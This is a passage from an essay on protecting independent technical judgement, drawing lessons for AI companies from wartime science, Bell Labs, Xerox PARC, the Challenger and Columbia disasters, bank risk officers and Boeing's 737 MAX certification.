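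On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill an estimate of what bombing could do to Germany. Studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other places, he wrote, showed that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber would drop about 40 tons in its lifetime, carrying three tons on each of about 14 flights. Britain expected to build 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on towns, that would be 200,000 tons, enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Germany's 58 largest towns had 22 million inhabitants, so most of those people would lose their homes, and he thought this would break the country's spirit.

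Tizard replied that Britain would probably have only 7,000 bombers. He also doubted that more than a quarter of the bombs, about 50,000 tons, would hit built-up areas. Blackett, by then an adviser to the navy, found that Lindemann had also mistakenly counted every bomb each new aircraft would drop in its lifetime, even though one that left the factory in June 1943 would still have nearly all its flights ahead of it.

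The novelist C. P. Snow, who had recruited scientists for the wartime government, made the dispute famous in *Science and Government* (1961). By his account, Tizard thought Lindemann's estimate was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and postwar surveys showed it was ten times too high. (Tizard's figure of 50,000 tons implies four times, not five.) Snow recalled a whiff of a witch hunt, with people calling Tizard a defeatist. He concluded that it is dangerous to have only one scientist, however able, among politicians who can't check what he tells them.

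Historians have objected that Lindemann didn't set the policy. On 14 February 1942, more than six weeks before his minute, the Air Ministry had ordered Bomber Command to target the morale of German civilians. Tizard told Lindemann that he didn't fundamentally disagree with bombing, only with the claim that it could be decisive on this scale. Snow also admired Tizard, and told the story as a contest between the two men. But some ministers were questioning the bombing campaign that spring, and the official historians, Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, thought that Lindemann's support did a good deal to protect it. Lindemann's estimate probably had more effect on how many aircraft and men Britain committed than on whether it bombed cities at all.

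Lindemann showed some independence. In 1941 he commissioned a study of photographs taken from bombers, which showed that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had come within five miles of them. This finding was very unwelcome to the air force. Yet eight months later he assured Churchill in a minute that German towns would be easy to find with modern equipment. Shortly after the minute, the scientists who studied the raids on Hull and Birmingham for him reported that they had found no panic in either town.

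Tizard and Blackett had independent judgement. They put their conclusions in writing to senior people, and Blackett kept an important post. But they lacked Lindemann's access to Churchill, the one man who could act on those conclusions. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Churchill held the formal authority, and Lindemann had much of the real authority because Churchill trusted him to do the calculations. A rule requiring major estimates to reach the leader with their critics' objections would have helped Tizard more than any protection from dismissal. The American survey of the bombing later estimated that 7.5 million Germans had been made homeless by the end of the war, after more than a million tons of bombs had been dropped.

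### Kapitsa writes to Stalin

The Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa had the access that Tizard lacked. He had written to Stalin for years, sometimes with success. His appeals to Soviet leaders helped free the theorist Lev Landau from prison in 1939. In August 1945 Stalin put Kapitsa on the Special Committee in charge of the Soviet bomb, under Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police.

*Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), by the historian David Holloway, describes two letters in which Kapitsa complained to Stalin about Beria. In the first, on 3 October, Kapitsa wrote that it was time Beria learned to respect scientists, and asked to leave the committee. In the second, on 25 November, he compared Beria to a conductor who waves the baton without understanding the score. He also criticised the decision to copy the American bomb, because he thought Soviet scientists could find a cheaper way of their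 own. He asked Stalin to show the second letter to Beria.

Stalin released Kapitsa from the committee in December. In April 1946 he wrote Kapitsa a friendly note, saying he had found much in the letters instructive. But that August the government dismissed Kapitsa as director of the research institute he had founded and from his post in the oxygen industry. The official reason was that his method of producing oxygen had fallen short. He spent the next several years doing experiments in a makeshift laboratory at his country house, and got his institute back only in 1955, after Stalin had died and the new leaders had executed Beria. According to a story Kapitsa heard later, Beria had wanted to arrest him, and Stalin had replied that he would remove Kapitsa from his posts but that Beria must not touch him.

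Kapitsa may have been wrong about the design, since the Soviet Union successfully tested its copy of the American plutonium bomb in August 1949. He hadn't seen the American design and may not have known how much Soviet spies had already learned about it, so nobody could expect him to give good advice about copying it. But his complaint about Beria didn't depend on the design. He lost his job, though his fame, and perhaps his usefulness, seem to have saved his life. An outsider would have found it hard to prove that his dismissal was retaliation, because Stalin's government could point to a genuine technical dispute about oxygen.

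### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Groves had a strong interest in hearing the truth about physics. If someone had skewed a measurement to please him, the bomb might have failed, and everyone would have known within two years. He therefore gave up little by allowing technical freedom. An AI company can sell a model for years before anyone learns that a reassuring safety report was wrong, if anyone ever does. Los Alamos is good evidence that a demanding boss can tolerate argument about how to reach his goal, but weak evidence that executives will welcome doubts about whether to release a product. The closest wartime equivalent of such doubts was the Franck Report.

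Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, an essay written after the film *Oppenheimer* came out, argues that the bomb was a clear target, whereas nobody can specify exactly what AI researchers are trying to build or which measurements should alarm them. It adds that many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers push for success even though it may hurt them. The essay's claim that scientists had substantial political influence at the time is less convincing. Oppenheimer and the rest of the panel had influence, at least while their advice suited the government, but the 70 people who signed Szilard's petition did not.

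War made it easier for scientists to accept orders. Crease notes in *The many roads to leadership* that Oppenheimer was much less successful after the war as director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he couldn't persuade the mathematicians and historians to eat lunch together. AI executives often appeal to a race with China or with rival companies, but their staff can doubt whether the race is necessary, while few physicists doubted that the war against Hitler was.

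The state could also punish people in ways that a company can't. The Franck Report carried a warning that showing it to an unauthorised person was a crime under the Espionage Act. A young man who gave up war work could lose his exemption from the draft. An AI researcher who criticises her employer risks her job and her unvested shares, but she can usually explain in public why she left, as Jacob Coxon did. Rotblat didn't publish his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project until about 40 years after he left.

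Few Manhattan Project scientists objected to the bomb, even though they had no financial stake in it. Absorption in the work, loyalty to colleagues, fear of the enemy and secrecy were enough to keep most of them silent. Taking away AI researchers' shares would therefore remove only one of several reasons for silence.

Wartime scientists had fewer employers to choose from than AI researchers have, but that mattered more in 1945 than in 1943. When Bacher and Rabi refused to wear uniforms in 1943, the government needed them and they could work on radar instead. By the time Szilard's colleagues petitioned Truman in 1945, they had finished the work the government needed most and no rival employer could use their bomb-making skills, so resigning would not have delayed anything. AI researchers who object only once a model is ready may be in the same position, especially if AI agents can build the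 next one.

Some writers on AI have expected the resemblance to grow. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take control of the most advanced AI research and move a few hundred core researchers to a secure site. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang opposed such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they thought it would provoke other countries to sabotage it. Both works are mainly about rivalry between states. Under a single government project, researchers would lose much of their current leverage because they could no longer leave for a rival employer, and they might also lose the right to explain themselves if they quit.

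The panel's deference on political questions is also harder to apply to a company. Its members had no claim to decide how the United States should use the bomb, but President Truman, who did decide, answered to voters. A chief executive may be right to tell his researchers that a release is not a scientific question, but he doesn't have an elected president's authority to decide it.

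## What did the great industrial laboratories learn about managing scientists?

The big American corporate laboratories of the twentieth century are closer predecessors of AI companies than the Manhattan Project is, because they also had to make money from the work of scientists who knew more than their managers. The most admired was Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor and information theory, the mathematics of sending messages.

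### A monopoly's laboratory

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly. In 1925 it set up Bell Labs with Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Western Electric paid for the design of the equipment it made, and AT&T paid for research, largely with fees from the local telephone companies it controlled. Regulators let those companies recover their costs through telephone bills, so callers ended up paying for the research, and they had no rival company to switch to while a physicist spent ten years on a problem. By the early 1980s, according to a summary on Slashdot, Bell Labs had about 25,000 staff and a budget of $2 billion a year.

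Funding was steady, but someone still had to fight for it. Mervin Kelly, a physicist who became director of research at Bell Labs in 1936 and its president in 1951, twice offered AT&T his resignation because he thought important work was short of funds. *Mervin Joe Kelly* (Pierce, 1975) recounts that he got the money both times.

Frank Jewett, the first president, was also a physicist, and Kelly boasted that all four presidents up to his time had doctorates in science and had "won their spurs in research". Bell Labs therefore fit Yann LeCun's rule that reputable scientists should run laboratories. LeCun also recommended that they get out of the way, which Kelly didn't do. He dictated the direction of technical programmes, working hours and even tidiness. One vice president learned never to oppose him in a meeting. Instead, he would wait until the next morning and mention aspects of the matter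 that Kelly might not be aware of, and Kelly would generally change his position, sometimes a great deal. This worked for a vice president who saw Kelly every day, but more junior staff relied on the managers between them and Kelly, whom the company had reportedly picked because they could stand his temper and shield everyone else from it.

Kelly's best-known defence of an unwelcome finding concerned a laboratory he didn't run. In 1953 the Secretary of Commerce, Sinclair Weeks, was about to dismiss Allen Astin, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, whose tests had shown that a commercial battery additive didn't work. Kelly, who sat on the bureau's advisory committee, and Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, went to see Weeks and told him to reappoint Astin. Weeks objected that this would be political suicide, but he did it. Astin had allies whom Weeks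 couldn't dismiss and who could reach President Eisenhower by telephone.

### The narrow fence

Gilliam reports in *How did places like Bell Labs know how to ask the right questions?* that only 7% to 18% of Bell Labs staff did basic research, depending on the year and on who was counting. Most of the others had ordinary bosses and assigned projects, though people often remember the lab as a place where scientists did whatever they liked.

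Even the basic researchers had what Gilliam calls a long leash and a narrow fence. They could explore for a while, but their work was supposed to have some bearing on telephones, and they couldn't refuse a colleague who asked for help. Another tenth of the staff, the systems engineers, studied the telephone network and the latest research to match problems to the people who might solve them. One executive liked to point out that a plastic covering for telephone cables had saved more than the laboratory's research budget for the decade in which its chemists developed the covering.

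John Pierce, who wrote the memoir of Kelly, arrived in 1936 with a new doctorate, and his managers put him to work on vacuum tubes. In an interview published as *John R. Pierce* (1982), he said he could "hardly think of a thing that I knew less about". They then left him alone to decide what to do about vacuum tubes, which he thought was "close to cruel and unusual punishment". He found useful problems by talking to the people who needed better tubes. He guessed that for every person who needs more freedom, ten need more help in finding their way. (By then he had been a manager for decades, and managers may be inclined to think so.)

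Claude Shannon, the inventor of information theory, rode a unicycle down the corridors, but only after he became famous. He also worked with his door closed, although according to The Marginalian (2012) nobody was supposed to shut a door after the war. When he left for a university in 1956, he wrote that his freedom had always seemed to him "something of a special favor".

Senior researchers also did not decide what AT&T did with their work. Pierce was a pioneer of communications satellites, and Bell Labs built one, Telstar, which went into orbit in 1962. Congress passed a law that year that kept AT&T out of the satellite business. "I took that hard," Pierce recalled in a passage quoted by the National Academy of Sciences (2024), but he added that he liked Bell Labs better than satellites.

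### DuPont changes direction

The chemical company DuPont gave a few scientists more freedom than most people had at Bell Labs, and then took some of it back. In December 1926, Charles Stine, the head of DuPont's central chemical department, asked the company's executives to pay for "pure science", according to *Science and Corporate Strategy* (1988), a history by David Hounshell and John Kenly Smith. Stine argued that publications would bring prestige, that interesting work would attract better chemists, and that DuPont could trade its findings for other people's. His last reason was that the research might lead to a useful product. The executives approved about $25,000 a month.

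Wallace Carothers, a young chemist at Harvard, turned DuPont down at first but joined in 1928 after the company raised its offer. He soon wrote to a friend that nobody asked how he spent his time. He chose to study how small molecules link up into very long ones. In April 1930 his group made both the synthetic rubber that DuPont later sold as neoprene and a strong synthetic fibre that melted at too low a temperature to be useful.

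Stine took a more senior post that June. His successor, Elmer Bolton, had doubted the value of the programme and wanted research to lead to products. Carothers had given up on fibres, but Bolton pressed him to return to them, and Carothers's group made nylon in 1935. Carothers preferred a different version of the material, but Bolton overruled him because the ingredients of the version now called nylon promised to be cheaper.

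This is close to the best sequence in Aghion and colleagues' model. Arguably, Carothers would never have studied long molecules under Bolton, but would have left the fibre undeveloped without him. But nylon was only one product, and after the Second World War DuPont spent far more on fundamental research in the hope of finding "new nylons". Hounshell and Smith judge the results disappointing.

### The eight who left Shockley

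Kelly sometimes interfered too little. According to a 1999 PBS profile, he had warnings that John Bardeen, one of the transistor's three inventors, was unhappy working with another, William Shockley. Kelly never stepped in, and Bardeen left for the University of Illinois, where he did the work that won him a second Nobel Prize.

Shockley left too, and in 1955 he founded a semiconductor laboratory in California with money from the industrialist Arnold Beckman. Gordon Moore, a chemist who was its eighteenth employee, described it in *The Accidental Entrepreneur*. None of Shockley's colleagues at Bell Labs came with him, and Moore later thought this should perhaps have made him suspicious.

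Shockley was an excellent physicist but understood people poorly. He started a project that only some of the staff were allowed to know about. When others said they wanted to publish, he went home, worked out a piece of theory, and told them the next day to fill in the details and put their names on it. A passage reproduced on the blog Afflictor adds that he posted everyone's salary on a bulletin board and called Bell Labs to check a result from Robert Noyce, one of his best physicists. After a minor problem at the company, he ordered the whole staff to take lie-detector tests. He also dropped the product they had joined to make, a cheap silicon transistor, for an obscure device whose purpose some of them didn't understand.

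Shockley once told Beckman, in front of the staff, that he could take them elsewhere if Beckman wasn't enthusiastic. He was treating their scarcity as his own bargaining power. A group of them went to Beckman themselves and, over a series of dinners, proposed that Shockley become an adviser, perhaps with a professorship at Stanford. PBS's *The Traitorous Eight Traitorously Leave Shockley Semiconductor* (1999) dates the appeal to May 1957. Beckman agreed to bring in a manager and reduce Shockley's powers, but two months later he decided this would destroy Shockley's career and left him in charge. Moore concluded that it is "awfully hard to push a Nobel Prize winner aside".

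Eight of the staff had tried and failed to remove their boss, and had made an enemy of him. They wrote to a New York investment bank to ask whether a company would hire them as a group, and the bankers suggested that they start their own company. More than 30 companies refused to back them before Fairchild Camera and Instrument agreed. Laws (2017), in *Fairchild Semiconductor*, puts its investment at $1.38 million. Each of the eight added $500, about a month's pay, and they signed the papers on 19 September.

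Shockley's company lasted only a few more years. He was as distinguished a scientist as any laboratory could have found to run it, so LeCun's rule can't be enough by itself. He also had nobody above him who would overrule him and no managers below him to shield the staff from his temper.

The eight soon faced defections themselves, when the general manager they had hired left with a group of colleagues and the company's book of manufacturing recipes to set up a competitor. Founding the company also gave them only temporary protection from executives. In 1968, when the parent company was about to pass Noyce over for chief executive, he and Moore left and founded Intel.

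### Bob Taylor leaves Xerox

Xerox, the copier company, opened its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1970 to invent the office of the future. Bob Taylor's computer science group built the Ethernet network and the Alto, an early personal computer. Taylor, a psychologist without a doctorate, didn't tell his researchers what to work on. They had to defend their ideas at informal meetings, and the Computer History Museum's *Xerox PARC* describes their colleagues' comments as frank and sometimes brutal.

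In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Robert (Bob) Taylor* (2008), Taylor describes how he left PARC. Computer research received less than a third of PARC's money, and Taylor thought it produced far more than the rest. He persuaded the centre's head, Bob Spinrad, to shift resources towards it. George Pake, the physicist in charge of all Xerox research, rejected the plan and put another physicist, Bill Spencer, in charge of half of PARC and later all of it.

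Spencer refused a pay rise that Taylor wanted for David Boggs, a co-inventor of Ethernet. Then he sent Taylor a letter of instructions, which included meeting him early every Monday morning, although Taylor usually started work at ten or eleven. Spencer also forbade Taylor to show the letter to anyone. Members of the laboratory appealed to the head of Xerox, David Kearns, without success. Taylor used his own right to appeal to Spencer's superiors, but he admitted that he did so mainly to give Spencer a hard time.

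In September 1983 Taylor announced at the weekly meeting that he was leaving, and walked out. Somebody then read aloud Spencer's letter and Taylor's reply. Spencer asked the room what they wanted him to do, and someone at the back told him to quit.

Taylor had no other job, but a few months later he was building a laboratory in Palo Alto for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Many of Pake's staff first learned of the move from an email in which Pake assured them of Xerox's commitment to computing. About a dozen had followed Taylor by January, and the Los Angeles Times' *How Bob Taylor assembled the team that invented personal computing* (2017) puts the eventual number at 15. Xerox objected to the hiring and even told Digital that it couldn't do research on networks of personal computers. Chuck Thacker, the Alto's main designer, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *Oral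 History of Charles (Chuck) Thacker* (2007) that the group never approached its old colleagues because Xerox had threatened dire results. Taylor told everyone who approached him to write to Xerox first to say they were looking for another job.

Spencer told the Los Angeles Times that Taylor was an extraordinary manager of his own people, but that his constant battles on their behalf had made PARC as a whole dysfunctional. Even if every laboratory head had fought for his staff as Taylor did, someone would still have had to divide the budget. Spencer also thought PARC's burst of invention was over by 1980, though its decline may have had little to do with Taylor.

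In both disputes, the staff raised their complaints internally before they quit, and their leaving did not reform the employer. Because the disputes were about direction, money and respect, they are good evidence of how scientists who are hard to replace react to a boss they despise, but they offer little evidence of whether a company will listen to a finding it dislikes.

### What the surveys found

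Sociologists began to study industrial scientists while Bell Labs was at its height. Simon Marcson, whose terms "executive authority" and "colleague authority" appear above, interviewed people at one large company's laboratory for *The Scientist in American Industry*. He found that recruits arrived expecting to work as they had at university, and that managers gradually persuaded them to adopt the company's goals. William Kornhauser drew on interviews at several laboratories and on others' studies for *Scientists in Industry* (1962). He argued that companies can't remove the strain between a scientist's loyalty to her profession and her employer's need for control, and shouldn't try, because a laboratory needs both.

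The largest set of data comes from *Scientists in Organizations* (1966), for which the psychologists Donald Pelz and Frank Andrews surveyed about 1,300 scientists and engineers in 11 industrial, government and university organisations. They asked who influenced each person's choice of goals, then compared the answers with the number of papers, patents and reports the person had produced and with ratings of the work by colleagues and supervisors.

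Scientists who set their goals entirely alone tended to do worse than those who shared the decision with others. People with more autonomy performed better in moderately coordinated departments but not in the loosest ones, apparently because there they had settled into narrow specialities and had few conversations that might have challenged them. Scientists with doctorates who spent all their time on research also did worse than those who spent about three-quarters of their time on it, which fits Bell Labs' rule about helping colleagues.

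These are correlations, and managers don't choose at random whom to leave alone. Suppose coordination has no effect, and a laboratory has 60 good scientists, whose work rates 8 out of 10, and 40 weak ones, whose work rates 4. Managers want the good ones in their planning meetings, so they include 50 of them and only 20 of the weak ones. The 70 people in the meetings will average 6.9, and the 30 left alone will average 5.3. A survey would find that shared goals go with better work, even though the meetings had achieved nothing. Ruling this out would require assigning scientists at random to tightly or loosely coordinated departments. Supervisors may also give higher ratings to people who consult them, as Prendergast's model would predict.

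Pelz and Andrews measured productivity, which isn't the same as independent judgement. A scientist who discusses her goals with her manager every week may well write better papers but find it harder to tell him that his favourite project has failed.

Lotte Bailyn's interviews in industrial laboratories help explain why complete freedom can disappoint. She concluded that companies often grant scientists freedom to choose problems and freedom to choose methods in the wrong order. They tell a new recruit to find her own problem before she knows what the company needs, then closely supervise how she works on it. Bailyn thought they should assign the problem and let her choose the method, then let her choose more of her problems as she gained experience.

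### Promotion without management

A scientist who wanted more pay and status usually had to become a manager, so the company could lose a good researcher and end up with a bad manager. Many companies responded by adding a second set of ranks for people who kept doing technical work, an arrangement called a dual career ladder. A senior scientist might earn as much as a department head without supervising anyone. IBM has appointed Fellows since 1963 and originally gave them several years to work on whatever they liked.

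The evidence that the dual ladder works is weak. In *The Dual Ladder* (1986), Thomas Allen and Ralph Katz asked nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists at nine American organisations what they wanted from their careers. Almost half preferred interesting projects to promotion on either ladder. Critics have complained that companies use the technical ranks to console failed managers, and that the higher ranks bring a title and a salary but no control over budgets or people. LeCun's title at Meta similarly gave him little control over either.

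Bell Labs gave most of its professionals the same title, "member of technical staff", and OpenAI and Anthropic have copied it. A shared title may make it easier for a junior researcher to contradict a senior one, but it doesn't entitle her to any of the lab's computing power.

### What AI companies can copy

AI companies have several of the things people admire about Bell Labs. Scientists run some of them, their researchers sit close to the engineers who need the results, their purpose is clear, and they have plenty of money. But they lack AT&T's protection from competition, which affected nearly everything else at Bell Labs.

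AT&T was relaxed about publication because it had a telephone monopoly. Bell Labs kept the transistor secret for about six months while its lawyers prepared patents, roughly as long as Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers. It then announced the invention and licensed it widely, since no licensee could use it to take over the telephone network.

AT&T also bore the consequences of its engineers' mistakes. Kelly's group had raised the life of the tubes that amplified long-distance calls from 1,000 hours to 80,000. If a tester had exaggerated that figure, AT&T would have had to replace the tubes. An AI company, by contrast, may avoid most of the consequences of a wrong safety report.

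But researchers at a monopoly can also produce results that its managers don't want. In *Suppressing Innovation* (1993), the historian Mark Clark described how Bell Labs engineers built a working telephone answering machine in the 1930s and AT&T kept it off the market, partly because managers feared that people would make fewer calls if calls could be recorded.

Industrial laboratories lost much of their freedom when their parent companies lost protection from competition. AT&T agreed to break itself up in 1982, and Hackaday's *What Would It Take To Recreate Bell Labs?* (2024) traces the laboratory's decline through the repeated divisions that followed. Google has had a similar experience. Its profits from internet search supported DeepMind for years, and in 2024 an American judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Once Google had a serious rival in AI, it could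 still afford the research, but DeepMind became less willing to publish it.

Start-ups have even less protection. Gilliam argues in *Lessons from history's greatest R&D labs* that a company whose investors expect fast-growing revenue within a year or two can't usually behave like an ambitious laboratory, though he thinks DeepMind managed it in its early years by resisting its investors. Without a monopoly to fund research, competitors can share the cost. Butler, in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, gives the example of the microchip industry, where companies jointly fund university research and each member can use the results without paying royalties. This arrangement might suit research on controlling AI, which every company needs, better than research on making models more capable, which each company wants to keep for itself.

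## How do hazardous industries keep technical judgement independent?

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning because the weather would be too cold. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

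### The night before the launch

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of each booster. Rubber hardens in the cold, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the first ring in two joints. The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26°F. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the rings reached at least 53°F.

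Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, had reasons to object to Thiokol's recommendation not to launch. Gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F, and two tests suggested that a ring would still work at 30°F. No launch rule covered the temperature of the joints, and he didn't want to invent one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights. He may also have asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice.

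Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about 30 minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Then the most senior manager, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Nobody spoke up when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed.

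Lund later testified that NASA had always made Thiokol prove its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he tried to prove they would fail and couldn't.

The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, found that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also found that Marshall tended to keep serious problems to itself. The officials in charge of the launch never heard about Thiokol's objection, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

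The engineers could have made a stronger case. When someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do so. But he did have data from the earlier flights, including those with no damage. The commission later compared all 24 and found ring damage on all four of the coldest flights but only three of the other 20. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about one in 300. Thiokol's engineers had learned of the forecast only that afternoon, so they needed more time as well as more protection.

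### Breaking the rules or moving them

According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the commission believed that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that the managers hadn't knowingly broken any rules, but that over several years they and their engineers had come to accept damage that the original design didn't allow. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

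In Vaughan's account, the first damaged ring alarmed people. They analysed it, found that the ring could have lost more material and still sealed the joint, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared the next damaged ring with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the design. Each step followed NASA's procedures. By January 1986, a worry without numbers to support it could not meet the standard of proof that the engineers had helped enforce.

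Some of the testimony supports her. NASA had formally restricted launches in July 1985 because of the rings, and Mulloy had waived the restriction for six flights in a row. Arnold Aldrich, the head of the shuttle programme, testified that Marshall's booster project didn't class erosion of the rings as an anomaly, so it never filed the reports that would have alerted him. Mulloy still believed after the accident that he'd had no reason to tell Aldrich about the call.

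But Vaughan's theory of gradual acceptance doesn't explain Lund's change of mind as well as it explains why NASA was flying with faulty joints at all. Lund had agreed with his engineers earlier that evening, and hardly any new evidence came up in those 30 minutes. The commission's finding about a major customer better explains why Thiokol gave way.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers override a danger they recognise, it helps to protect the engineers and make sure that senior officials hear them. If a whole group has relaxed its standards together, there may be no one inside it who objects, so someone outside the project has to be responsible for the standards.

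### What the Columbia investigators wanted

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck a wing during launch. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers by then treated this as a maintenance problem.

NASA set up a safety office at its headquarters after the Challenger accident. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that safety staff elsewhere in NASA still got much of their funding from the programmes they checked. Government auditors had pointed out this problem in 1990. The board also rejected NASA's claim that any employee could stop an operation at the mere glimmer of a problem.

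The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority that would set technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a standard. It would get its funding directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to a report by Graham Warwick for the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

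### NASA's Technical Authority

NASA responded with a system called Technical Authority, which gives selected people in engineering, safety and health the job of checking the programmes they work with. NASA's requirements for space flight programmes, in the version that ran until January 2026, describe how it works. The Administrator, who heads NASA, delegates the authority through the agency's technical chiefs to the directors of its centres. A centre's director appoints the chief engineer of a major project with the approval of NASA's Chief Engineer. The project's manager must also agree, and so has some say in who checks the project. The centre signs the chief engineer's appraisal, and the post is funded from outside the project.

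Before a project's manager can formally accept a serious safety risk, the technical authorities must agree on the technical merits, and the safety organisation must agree that the risk is acceptable. The people who will face the danger, or their spokesperson, must also consent, as must their supervisors, though nobody seems to have asked Challenger's crew for their consent.

Anyone on a NASA team can raise a Formal Dissent. If there is time, the two sides write down the facts they agree on and their reasons for disagreeing. They send this to the next level of management and notify the level above that. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can appeal all the way to the Administrator. Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020), a dissent needs a sound rationale and can't rest on "vague or unyielding opposition". Boisjoly could probably have met that standard because he had a mechanism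 and photographs, even though he couldn't quantify his concern.

This is weaker than what the board wanted, which was engineers who had nothing to do with cost or schedule. The technical authorities are supposed to help a project balance safety against both. A manager can also "proceed at risk" while an appeal continues, as long as the next level of management knows. That may be sensible for a design that engineers can change later, but it does not help someone who objects to a launch.

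It is hard to find out how often Technical Authority changes decisions, and the best-known cases are mixed. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another source of loose foam. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch. The two officials didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. In February 2009 NASA reviewed a planned launch and postponed it for several weeks, because engineers couldn't yet explain why a fuel valve had broken on an earlier flight. In August 2024 it decided to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home empty, although Boeing thought it could safely carry its two astronauts. NASA's leaders said that the memory of the lost shuttles had influenced them, so that decision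 can't be credited to Technical Authority alone.

NASA classed the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only in February 2026. That month NASA's outside safety panel recommended a rule requiring managers to declare mishaps promptly. As with the O-rings, whoever decides what counts as an anomaly also decides which problems other people hear about. The panel also worried that NASA might not have enough experts to do the checking. According to SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit*, budget cuts were about to reduce the agency's staff to its smallest since 1960.

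### Paying the people who check a bank

A bank's risk officer can refuse a trade that would earn her colleagues a lot of money. If her bonus were 0.1% of the trading desk's profit, refusing a trade that would make $50 million in profit would cost her $50,000.

After the financial crisis of 2008, the international body that preceded the Financial Stability Board issued the *Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), which require banks to pay risk and control staff in a manner "independent of the business areas they oversee and commensurate with their key role". If pay only had to be independent, a bank could comply by offering a low flat salary, which would attract few people capable of challenging a trader. The rule doesn't stop a risk officer from owning the bank's shares.

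There is good evidence that pay affects judgements about risk. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper, 2015) describes an experiment in which Indian loan officers assessed real past applications. Officers who earned a bonus for every loan they approved were less discriminating than those whose pay depended on whether the loans were repaid. The officers were experienced professionals, but they were making lending decisions, not checking someone else's.

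Evidence about the people who do the checking is weaker. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli, in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), scored large American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management, partly by comparing the chief risk officer's pay with the chief executive's. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. This supports giving risk officers high status, but it doesn't test the 2009 rule, which came later and concerns how banks calculate pay. A bank's caution may also lead it both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to make fewer bad loans.

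Setting technical staff's pay independently doesn't protect them from dismissal. Paul Moore, the former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a British bank that had to be rescued in 2008, told Parliament in 2009 that the bank's chief executive had dismissed him for warning that it was growing too fast. His replacement came from sales. HBOS denied that his warnings were the reason for his dismissal, and said an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG had found no merit in his claims.

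Banks also have supervisors whom they can't dismiss. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of bank supervision to three things: the bank doesn't control the supervisor's pay, the supervisor can follow a known series of steps from a question to an order, and the supervisor can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. The paper acknowledges that this can fail too. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had broad powers, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

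### Boeing checks its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American airliners, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It once appointed individual Boeing engineers for this work, and they reported to the FAA. Under a system adopted in 2009, Boeing chose and managed these engineers. An FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

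Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a 2020 report by a committee of the House of Representatives, found that a Boeing employee who represented the FAA had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of respondents had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

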